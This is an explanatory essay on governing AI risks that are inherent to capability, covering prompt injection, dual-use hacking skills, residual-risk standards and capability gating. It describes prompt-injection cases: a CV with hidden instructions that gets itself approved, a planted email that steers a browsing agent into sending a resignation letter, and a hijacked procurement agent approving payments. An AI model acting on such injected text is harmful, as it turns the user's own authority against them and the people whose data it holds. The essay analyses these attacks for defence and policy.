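# Governing AI risks that cannot be patched because they are the capability itself

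## Hazards that come with the function itself

Software makers deal with most security problems by issuing a patch, which removes a fault and leaves the product's function intact. Some hazards of present AI systems cannot be patched this way because the harm comes from the same ability that people want. An assistant that reads web pages and email for its user also reads whatever strangers have put there. A model that can find and repair flaws in a program can also find them for an attack, and a chatbot that is good at changing minds can change them for the worse. An *inherent hazard* is a source of harm that nobody can remove from a system without removing some of its function. A *defect* is a departure from the way the maker meant the product to work, or a design choice that could reasonably have been safer. The distinction matters for governance because a defect should be repaired, while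 an inherent hazard requires someone to decide how much danger to accept and who should bear the losses.

The clearest example comes from computer security. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a new attack with an old one. It starts with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the database may run part of that text as a command, so an ordinary web form can expose everything in the database. Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer sets the command in advance and sends the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database can never run that text as an instruction, whatever it contains. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

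A language model takes in text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page under discussion all arrive in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism separates instructions from other material. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this by placing text in content that the system reads, and the system acts on it as if its user had written it. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, or they can label the outside material, but David C regards all such methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. SQL injection has a complete remedy, but he thinks it very possible that prompt injection never will.

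### The inherently confusable deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a term from the operating-systems engineer Norm Hardy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

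Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His solution was to give it separate tokens, each of which both identified a file and carried permission to write to it. The compiler would write the user's output with the token the user had supplied, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no token for it.

The same problem can arise when a language model takes the compiler's place. A recruiter's system instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then appends each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the document to approve the CV for interview. The model processes the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as one run of tokens, so the candidate's may have the same effect as if the recruiter had typed it. If it does, the system approves the candidate with the recruiter's authority,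 which the candidate never had. Hardy could separate the two authorities, but a language model has nothing inside it to attach separate authorities to, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that the confusion will sometimes happen and limiting what it can lead to. If the system can only score CVs, the damage is a wasted interview. If it can also use other tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

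Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, the two being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

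½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so the error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all. Common words such as "the" and "you" occur in both instructions and data and enter the model in identical form, so at the point of entry there is always some overlap. Untrusted text then flows into the computations that decide on refusals and actions, and no finite amount of training can certify the model's behaviour over the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content.

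The proof is weaker at one point than the paper's abstract suggests. For the deeper layers, where context has already altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it, and a well-trained model might make it very small. They rule out a guarantee against attacks but do not estimate how often attacks succeed. They also list designs that their result does not cover, including separate processing channels for trusted and untrusted text, and a policy engine outside the model that decides which actions may go ahead. David C likewise recommends conventional, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do.

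Other specialists are slightly more open to the possibility of a fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as a research problem, qualified by "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reports the same assessment from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which ranks prompt injection first among software weaknesses in language-model applications.

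### Remove the hazard and see what goes with it

One can test whether a hazard is inherent by asking how much of the function would be lost if the hazard were removed entirely. An SQL injection vulnerability is a defect because removing it from a website changes nothing that visitors notice. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2307.75 Product defective in design or formulation* (2005) uses a similar idea. It exempts, on certain conditions, harm from a characteristic that nobody could eliminate "without substantially compromising the product's usefulness".

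The danger in browsing is that an outsider misdirects the system. An *agent*, an AI model that takes actions such as clicking, sending messages or running commands, would be safe from this if it never read anything an outsider had written, but then it could not browse. Under a milder rule, which David C mentions and finds attractively simple, a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* adds that the proposal's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant reading a stranger's meeting request could not check its user's calendar, because the stranger has no right to see it. Having the agent ignore every instruction in outside text would not help either, because a request to move the meeting to Friday is an instruction,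 and the user may well want the agent to act on it.

Code execution can be dangerous even when nobody has deceived the model, because the person giving the instructions may be the attacker and the skills needed to repair software can also be used to attack it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly trained its model Claude Mythos Preview to hack. It said the skills had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model substantially better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Such abilities are called *dual-use* because they can serve protective and harmful ends, often through the same steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for policymakers, since a model that refuses questions about cyberattacks also refuses to help the people defending against them.

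The test applies most strongly to persuasion, because in some uses the intended effect is itself the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two experiments. In one, a three-turn conversation with an AI system lowered 2,190 participants' belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still present two months later. In the other, AI-written political propaganda shifted the agreement of 8,221 participants by 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. Most readers will welcome the first result and dislike the second, but no component of the model produces only the second. Researchers distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but they disagree about where the line is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against manipulation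 will probably also curtail educational, emotional and commercial uses.

The test's result is a matter of degree and depends on what one counts as the function. A CV-scoring system loses little if its owner removes its ability to send email, but a general assistant loses much of its usefulness. It therefore helps to apply the test to one action at a time. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) takes roughly this approach, sorting agents by what they can do on their own, such as run code, search the internet or modify documents, because many different tools allow the same action. The result can also change as techniques improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports some progress towards removing certain hazardous abilities from models in a targeted way, but still describes it as challenging to ensure that a system with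 powerful capabilities cannot cause harm. The party applying the test may also have a stake in the result, since a developer facing an expensive repair has an incentive to call the hazard inherent.

A risk that cannot be patched can still be reduced. Training and filtering can lower the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the system to do what the attacker wants, but not to zero. The danger left after all the chosen safeguards are in place is the *residual risk*. David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how they reduce it. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system's security cannot tolerate the residual risk.

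A more basic objection to the whole exercise is that it looks for danger in the wrong place. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute separates hazards, the possibility of future harm, from harms, the damage people suffer, and argues that harms arise from the whole setting in which people use a system. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, where the failed levee drew the attention and led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although depleted public services and other deteriorating infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The point is fair, and it makes an inherent hazard less hopeless than it sounds, because a danger that nobody can remove from the model may still do little damage in the right setting.

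### Design, guard, inform

Engineers were dealing with machines that are dangerous because of what they do long before AI existed, and they have a settled order of measures. *Safety of machinery* (2003), an ISO standard, puts safer design first, safeguards second and information for users last. This ranking is based on experience that protection built into the machine's design tends to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard may fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. The 2010 edition keeps the same order, according to *3-step Method*, a guide from the manufacturer Keyence. The guide assigns all three steps to the designer and treats protective measures by users as a separate group.

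The designer of an industrial press can choose a force too weak to crush a hand when the job needs little force. But a press that shapes steel needs crushing force to do its job. The designer can still make the opening narrower, but most of the protection has to come from a guard and, where the guard leaves a gap, from a warning. Inherent hazards in AI likewise make developers rely less on safer design, the step engineers trust most, and more on guards and warnings, which they trust less.

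European law has adopted the sequence. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, adopt control measures where appropriate for risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that deploy the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article does not specify who decides this. Its third paragraph limits the duty to risks that development, design or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, so a provider could argue that the article does not cover a hazard that none of these can reduce. The recruiter's CV system would come under these rules as employment AI, but the National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed the date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

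Only the developer can change the model, so the developer is mostly responsible for the design step, for building safeguards into the product, and for first describing its dangers. The developer loses this control after releasing an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

The organisation that deploys a model decides what it can access, and so must build most of the safeguards against inherent hazards. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports NCSC advice of August 2026 that such organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards inside a model. For riskier uses, the NCSC advises them to run agents in a sandbox (a closed environment with limited connections), grant only the access a task requires, and keep the ability to halt the agent immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI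 services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, goes further and recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of its scenarios is a modern version of Hardy's compiler, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An intruder who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments under the agent's trusted identity, leaving logs that look legitimate.

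A regulator can require guards, forbid uses, decide who pays for harm and compel disclosure, even though it cannot redesign a product. It can also choose who must comply. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explained that the AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the most advanced capabilities. They expected only about 5 to 15 providers to face the corresponding obligations. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends that regulators also bring in outsiders, because firms that assess their own products lack independence.

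Users act last and have the fewest ways to protect themselves. They can decide which accounts to connect, read the warnings and check an action before approving it, but they cannot inspect hidden text in a page they never see or guard against a persuasive falsehood they have not recognised.

Six responses to inherent hazards are now being debated. Some developers and security agencies would reduce the risk as far as practical and then accept what remains. *Capability gating* makes an ability available only to certain users or for certain requests. A *deployment restriction* limits where a system may operate, or which data it may access and which actions it may take, regardless of the user. Liability makes a responsible party pay for the harm, and under *strict liability* that party must pay even if it was not careless. Insurance spreads the cost among many policyholders and puts a price on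 the risk, although one widely used model could cause a *correlated loss*, which affects many of them at once. Disclosure duties require developers to tell others what dangers remain, for instance in a *system card*, a report published with a model that describes its tests, safeguards and known risks.

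## The case for reducing the risk and accepting what remains

People drive, undergo surgery and use email even though crashes, surgical complications and fraud happen every day. They accept these dangers because the benefits are large and because engineers, surgeons and mail providers keep working to reduce them. Some developers think about inherent hazards in AI the same way. If the only way to eliminate a hazard is to remove the function, a demand for zero risk amounts to a ban. These developers would rather reduce the risk as far as is sensible, keep monitoring it, and offer the product.

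A ban also has drawbacks. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the UK Health and Safety Executive's 2001 account of how it makes decisions about dangerous work, uses electricity as an example. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it also heats homes and runs lifts and life-support machines, and so saves many more lives than it takes.

Anyone who deploys an AI agent will find it hard to avoid accepting some risk, whether or not they have considered how much. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, written partly by Singapore's government technology agency, predicts that significant risk will remain even after an organisation has put several controls in place.

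### The Atlas browser and its response loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) applies this position to a product. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which the model views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). It expects to work on the problem for years.

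Companies let employees read email even though no one has managed to end fraud against people. They train their staff, filter messages, require a second signature on large payments and absorb the losses that still occur. OpenAI's long-term goal is for users to trust its agent as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and even a colleague like that is sometimes tricked.

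The comparison is weaker at scale. A swindler who deceives one accountant has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. But Atlas agents share a model, so an attack that works on one user's agent may work on many others.

OpenAI reduces the risk through a loop that begins with an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by rewarding successful attacks (reinforcement learning). The attacker drafts an attack, and a simulator shows how the browsing agent would react, including the reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. The attacker can revise its draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI hopes that access to the agent's reasoning, together with its computing power, will let it find attacks before criminals do.

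Some of the attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to ignore the instructions that fooled the old one. By the time of the December 2025 post, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also studies the records of successful attacks to improve the protection around the model, such as monitoring and the model's safety instructions. When outsiders try a new technique against real users, OpenAI feeds it into the same process.

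A round of retraining makes the agent more resistant to the attacks it has practised on but, unlike a parameterised query, leaves an unknown number of others. OpenAI concedes that deterministic guarantees are hard to give here, and aims to make attacks more difficult and more expensive. This is sensible, since a criminal who has to spend more than he can expect to steal has little reason to continue. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it is hard to judge how far the loop achieves this aim.

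Users also have to help reduce the risk. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires access, or to log in only to specific sites. The agent asks for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and users should check that the action and the information it shares are right. They should also give narrow instructions, because hidden text can more easily influence an agent told to handle an inbox however it sees fit. This is good advice, but following all of it makes a general agent less convenient, and OpenAI acknowledges that narrow instructions do not eliminate the risk.

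Developers also accept residual risk where the stakes are much higher. Anthropic says that, with its safeguards in place, the risk of its models contributing to a chemical or biological catastrophe is low but not negligible. Judging whether that is low enough requires a standard for acceptable risk, which other dangerous industries have had to put in writing.

### How low is low enough?

HSE first published its tolerability framework in 1988 and still relies on it, with its principles unchanged. The framework sorts risks into three regions. HSE regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", of the kind that people treat as trivial in daily life. People tolerate the risks in between in return for a benefit, provided that someone assesses each risk on the best available evidence, keeps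 it as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews it periodically in case knowledge or techniques have changed.

HSE sets the boundary between broadly acceptable and tolerable risk at a 1 in a million chance of death per year for an individual. The upper limit of tolerable risk is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good. HSE also proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

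On this scale, "low but not negligible" seems to belong in the middle region, but the phrase is too vague to be sure. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses a model to kill 50 people might seem low to many readers, but it would be five times HSE's limit. HSE devised that limit for industrial installations and warns that it may not suit very different risks, so it is useful here for a sense of scale but not for judging Anthropic.

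Within the tolerable region, the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") determines how much more the owner of a risk must do to reduce it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects any safeguard whose cost exceeds its benefit. ALARP may still require that safeguard, and the larger the initial risk, the larger the excess cost the owner must bear.

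HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would plainly be proportionate. It has no formula for the cases in between. It usually compares a company's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no such practice, in which case the company must work from first principles, weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. HSE also tells its staff that accidents can still happen when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because only stopping the activity would remove the risk altogether.

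Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires that the remaining risk be acceptable but sets no numerical threshold. The requirement does not apply yet. The regulation that postponed it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028 to comply, eight months longer than stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. A general browsing agent would probably fall outside Article 9 unless someone deployed it in one of those fields.

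### Who signs

Several industries record the decision to accept a risk in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains how it would work for advanced AI. The developer records every step taken against a hazard, and a "risk owner", or duty holder, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under British health and safety law, the duty holder is whoever creates the risk, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). By analogy, the developer would be responsible for the risk from the model, and a company that connected it to its payment system would be responsible for the risk from that connection.

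Feakins and colleagues use the example of knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers train models on a huge body of text that contains some of this knowledge, and they cannot remove all of it. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests and, when that proves imperfect, add another round of training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to formally accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

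Signing off on a risk is only as sound as the safety work behind it. Feakins and colleagues complain that many safety cases for AI begin just before release and amount to saying that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests only add to that evidence. They also point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity term in the risk calculation would be practically infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how, since no sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. The calculation is more useful for ordinary losses.

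### A worked example

Suppose that people run 10 million agent sessions a day, that one session in 100,000 meets an attack, and that 0.2% of those attacks succeed. These are assumptions, not measurements. The expected number of compromised sessions is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.002 = 0.2 a day

or about 73 a year. A person who ran one session every day would face a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 137,000.

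With numbers like these, a precaution can easily cost more than it saves. If the developer added a five-second check to every session, users would together spend about 13,900 hours a day on it. Even if the check stopped every attack, users would spend almost 70,000 hours for each compromise avoided. At $20 an hour that is about $1.4 million, so the check makes sense only if a typical compromise does about that much damage. Asking for confirmation only before certain consequential actions, as Atlas does, takes much less of users' time.

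The result depends heavily on the loss per event and on how often attackers try. The table varies both and keeps the attack success rate at 0.2%.

| Sessions that meet an attack | Compromises a year | Yearly loss at $500 each | Yearly loss at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.3 | $3,650 | $365,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 73 | $36,500 | $3.65 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,300 | $3.65 million | $365 million |

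The yearly loss differs by a factor of 100,000 between the mildest case and the worst, although the model is equally resistant to attack in both. To offset a hundredfold rise in attacks, the developer would have to cut the success rate from 0.2% to 0.002%. Such a rise is plausible, since OpenAI notes that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful. Road accidents are different because hazards such as ice do not become more common when drivers are richer.

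A low success rate also offers less comfort when one attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 100 attempts, 63% after 500 and 86% after 1,000. Security researchers therefore distrust a low success rate for single attempts.

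The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that earlier results don't affect later ones. An *adaptive attacker*, who changes the attack in response to how the system behaves, violates that condition. OpenAI describes human attackers as trying one strategy after another, learning from the results and building on what worked. Their chances improve as they go, so the formula understates the danger.

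The average can also overstate the risk. Suppose that, of 1,000 different attacks, two always work against a certain model and the other 998 never do, so the average success rate is 0.2%. Someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.2% chance of success, not the 86% that 1,000 independent attempts would give. But someone who has identified a working attack can use it successfully on every agent that runs the same model. The 73 compromises a year might then be an average of several years with few compromises and one afternoon with hundreds. In that case, users' safety depends mainly on how quickly the developer notices the attack and responds, which is a good reason to use OpenAI's loop rather than rely on an average.

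HSE similarly warns that a short run of data on industrial accidents can miss the rare disaster, and that the accident rate may not stay constant as technology changes. It therefore advises against relying on numerical estimates alone. Where nobody can estimate the likelihood, HSE works from credible scenarios, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. For a browsing agent, that means asking what an attacker with full control of it could do with the accounts the user has connected.

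### Missing limits and other people's risks

A company that says it has accepted a risk should be able to state what level of risk it would have refused. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI looked for such limits in the published frameworks of twelve AI developers. These frameworks describe how a company will manage catastrophic risks, such as those from biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The researchers scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

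Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed it as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also without a probability. No developer committed in its framework to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them.

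The scores measure what companies have put in writing, and a developer may apply stricter limits internally than it publishes. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since it compares AI companies with nuclear power and aviation, which had decades to develop their methods. Even so, Stelling and colleagues rightly point out that a company without a stated risk tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it happens to choose, and outsiders cannot see when it lowers the standard.

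Developers can reply that a precise number would be a pretence, since nobody knows the yearly probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. HSE's experience partly supports them. Its numerical limits "rarely bite", most industries do much better than the limits require, and inspectors usually judge a company by good practice. But a tolerance can be qualitative. Meta earned 75% on the qualitative part of this criterion by listing the outcomes it must prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. A browser developer could commit to suspending a feature if attackers repeatedly got it to send money, and users could then hold the company to that commitment.

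Some frameworks measure a developer's risk relative to that of its competitors. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, which the company replaced in February 2026, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. This reasoning is sound for a single decision by one company, since holding back a model when an equally capable one is freely available gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and the total risk can rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

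HSE's use of good practice also involves comparison with other companies, but with safeguards that these clauses lack. The regulator has to recognise a practice as good enough before a company can rely on it, and the upper limits on risk stay the same whatever competitors do.

The everyday comparisons are least convincing on who bears the risk. A surgical patient receives the benefit, runs the risk and signs the consent form. With a browsing agent, the developer earns the revenue, while much of the risk falls on the user and on people who never chose the product, such as a client whose tax documents are in the user's mailbox. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. HSE can also act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas across the British population was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable line.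 HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were saving money by skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants at risk.

A defender of acceptance can answer that users share in the benefits, can choose not to connect their accounts, and could be compensated when something goes wrong, as the section on liability discusses. This answer is fair for a misdirected purchase but much weaker for a chemical attack, because the victims cannot opt out of the risk and may not survive to claim compensation.

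Someone with a broader mandate than the developer can accept a risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. HSE's limit for disasters comes from such a decision. Canvey Island, on the Thames, had hazardous industrial installations clustered next to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Feakins and colleagues likewise want regulators, users and developers to decide together how much residual risk to tolerate. But Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that AI developers seek outside guidance when they set their risk tolerances.

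Public involvement can also produce a stricter answer than one based on statistics alone. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, HSE noted that the historical risk of death in such activities was low. The public nevertheless supported a licensing system of the kind normally reserved for explosives and nuclear installations, and the government introduced one in 1996. This response, which some would call an overreaction, reflected how much care people expected from companies that take children out to sea, and an average death rate does not measure that expectation.

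Finally, a policy of accepting risk needs a limit. HSE considers a ban when no available control can bring a risk down to a tolerable level. In 1967, for example, Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose vapour was very difficult to contain. The AI frameworks are vaguer about this limit. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest capability thresholds if its safeguards were inadequate, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", and would itself decide whether they were.

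## The case for limiting who may use the capability

A developer that finds a risk too great to accept can limit who may use the capability instead of withdrawing the model. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both want a list of the weak points in the hospital's network. As long as the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can ask who wants the list, serve the hospital and refuse the gang. It can also give the hospital access first, so that the team can fix the weak points before the gang gets a comparable tool.

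Capability gating suits hazards in which the user may be the attacker. It does little against prompt injection, where the user is the victim, because a browsing agent reads the same hostile web page whether or not its user has verified their identity.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI tried an early form of gating in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risk, but OpenAI had no control over the model after releasing it because anyone could download and keep a copy.

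In *Structured Access* (2022), the governance researcher Toby Shevlane described a way to keep that control. The developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface it runs. The developer can then limit what each user does, watch for abuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

Anthropic applied this idea strictly in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills had emerged without specific training, only to selected organisations that defend or maintain critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put their number at about 40. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before similar models reached the public or criminals, and it expected that to happen soon. The same week, Anthropic predicted in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) that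 AI models would find vast numbers of old bugs within 24 months and turn them into working attacks.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they differ only in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but questions about cybersecurity, or about most of biology and chemistry, were answered by a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to the Glasswing partners. The split let Anthropic sell the model's skill in finance, law and ordinary programming without first solving the dual-use problem.

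### How the system sorts a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage screening process. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It adds little computation because it reuses calculations the model already makes. The probe passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

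In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. A weaker answer is usually better than none for an honest user, and it gives an attacker nothing that the weaker model did not already offer.

Deciding what to block is harder. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, and intends to allow plainly protective work, such as fixing known flaws. In between are low-risk tasks, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, and high-risk tasks, such as penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system with its owner's permission to see whether a criminal could. A penetration tester and a criminal may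 type identical requests. Anthropic concludes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and neither can be determined from the wording of a request.

Because the classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

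A calculation with invented figures shows what this costs. Suppose that users send a million cybersecurity requests and that 1 in 1,000 comes from an attacker. The classifier catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so the malicious share of everything it blocks is

990 / (990 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

When attackers are rare, most of the people that even an accurate classifier blocks are innocent, and a wider margin increases their share. Knowing who the users are can reduce it. If security professionals sent 80% of the wrongly blocked requests, exempting them would let 39,960 more legitimate requests through. The exemption does little harm as long as few attackers can pass for professionals.

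### Source code and compiled programs

In July 2026, Anthropic changed which searches for software flaws it allows with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that any user may have it search source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write software. The safeguards still block the same search in binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Companies often sell the binary and keep the source code private.

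Anthropic reasons that looking for bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software, for hobbyists as well as professionals, while someone who has only the binary is more often trying to attack another party's product. It presents this as a tendency and concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary.

Drawing the line at source code lets some attackers through and stops some defenders. An attacker can have Opus 5 search open-source software just as a maintainer would, while a hospital that bought a program without its source code can't have the model check it. Allowing source-code searches was fairly safe for Opus 5, which was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning a flaw into a working attack. But Anthropic later extended the permission to Fable 5.1, a stronger model, so more now depends on the classifier that is supposed to block users from turning flaws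 into working attacks.

### Verification programmes

People whose work is restricted can apply for an exemption. Anthropic has done the most to formalise this through its Cyber Verification Program, which it reorganised into three tiers in October 2026. OpenAI's counterpart began in early 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. By the time of GPT-5.5 it had three levels, from ordinary safeguards to a specialised model, and it now belongs to a product family called Daybreak. The table compares the tiers the two companies offered in late 2026.

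| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie; organisations also give registration details |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools for tests | Proof of security work, background checks on staff |
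| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying for themselves | Similar defensive work, on some models | Individuals need identity verification, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Review of the organisation; the newest specialised model needs separate approval |

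In April, Axios contrasted Anthropic's restrictive approach with OpenAI's effort to spread its tools widely among defenders. The two companies have since partly reversed positions. Every Anthropic tier now includes the Mythos models, up to Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that vary by tier. Freelance researchers can apply with a paid subscription and a passport, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI is more cautious with its latest models. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Daybreak Red relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

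Approved users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in all tiers. Both companies restrict approved users to systems they own or have permission to test, and neither lets them pass their access on to customers without a further arrangement.

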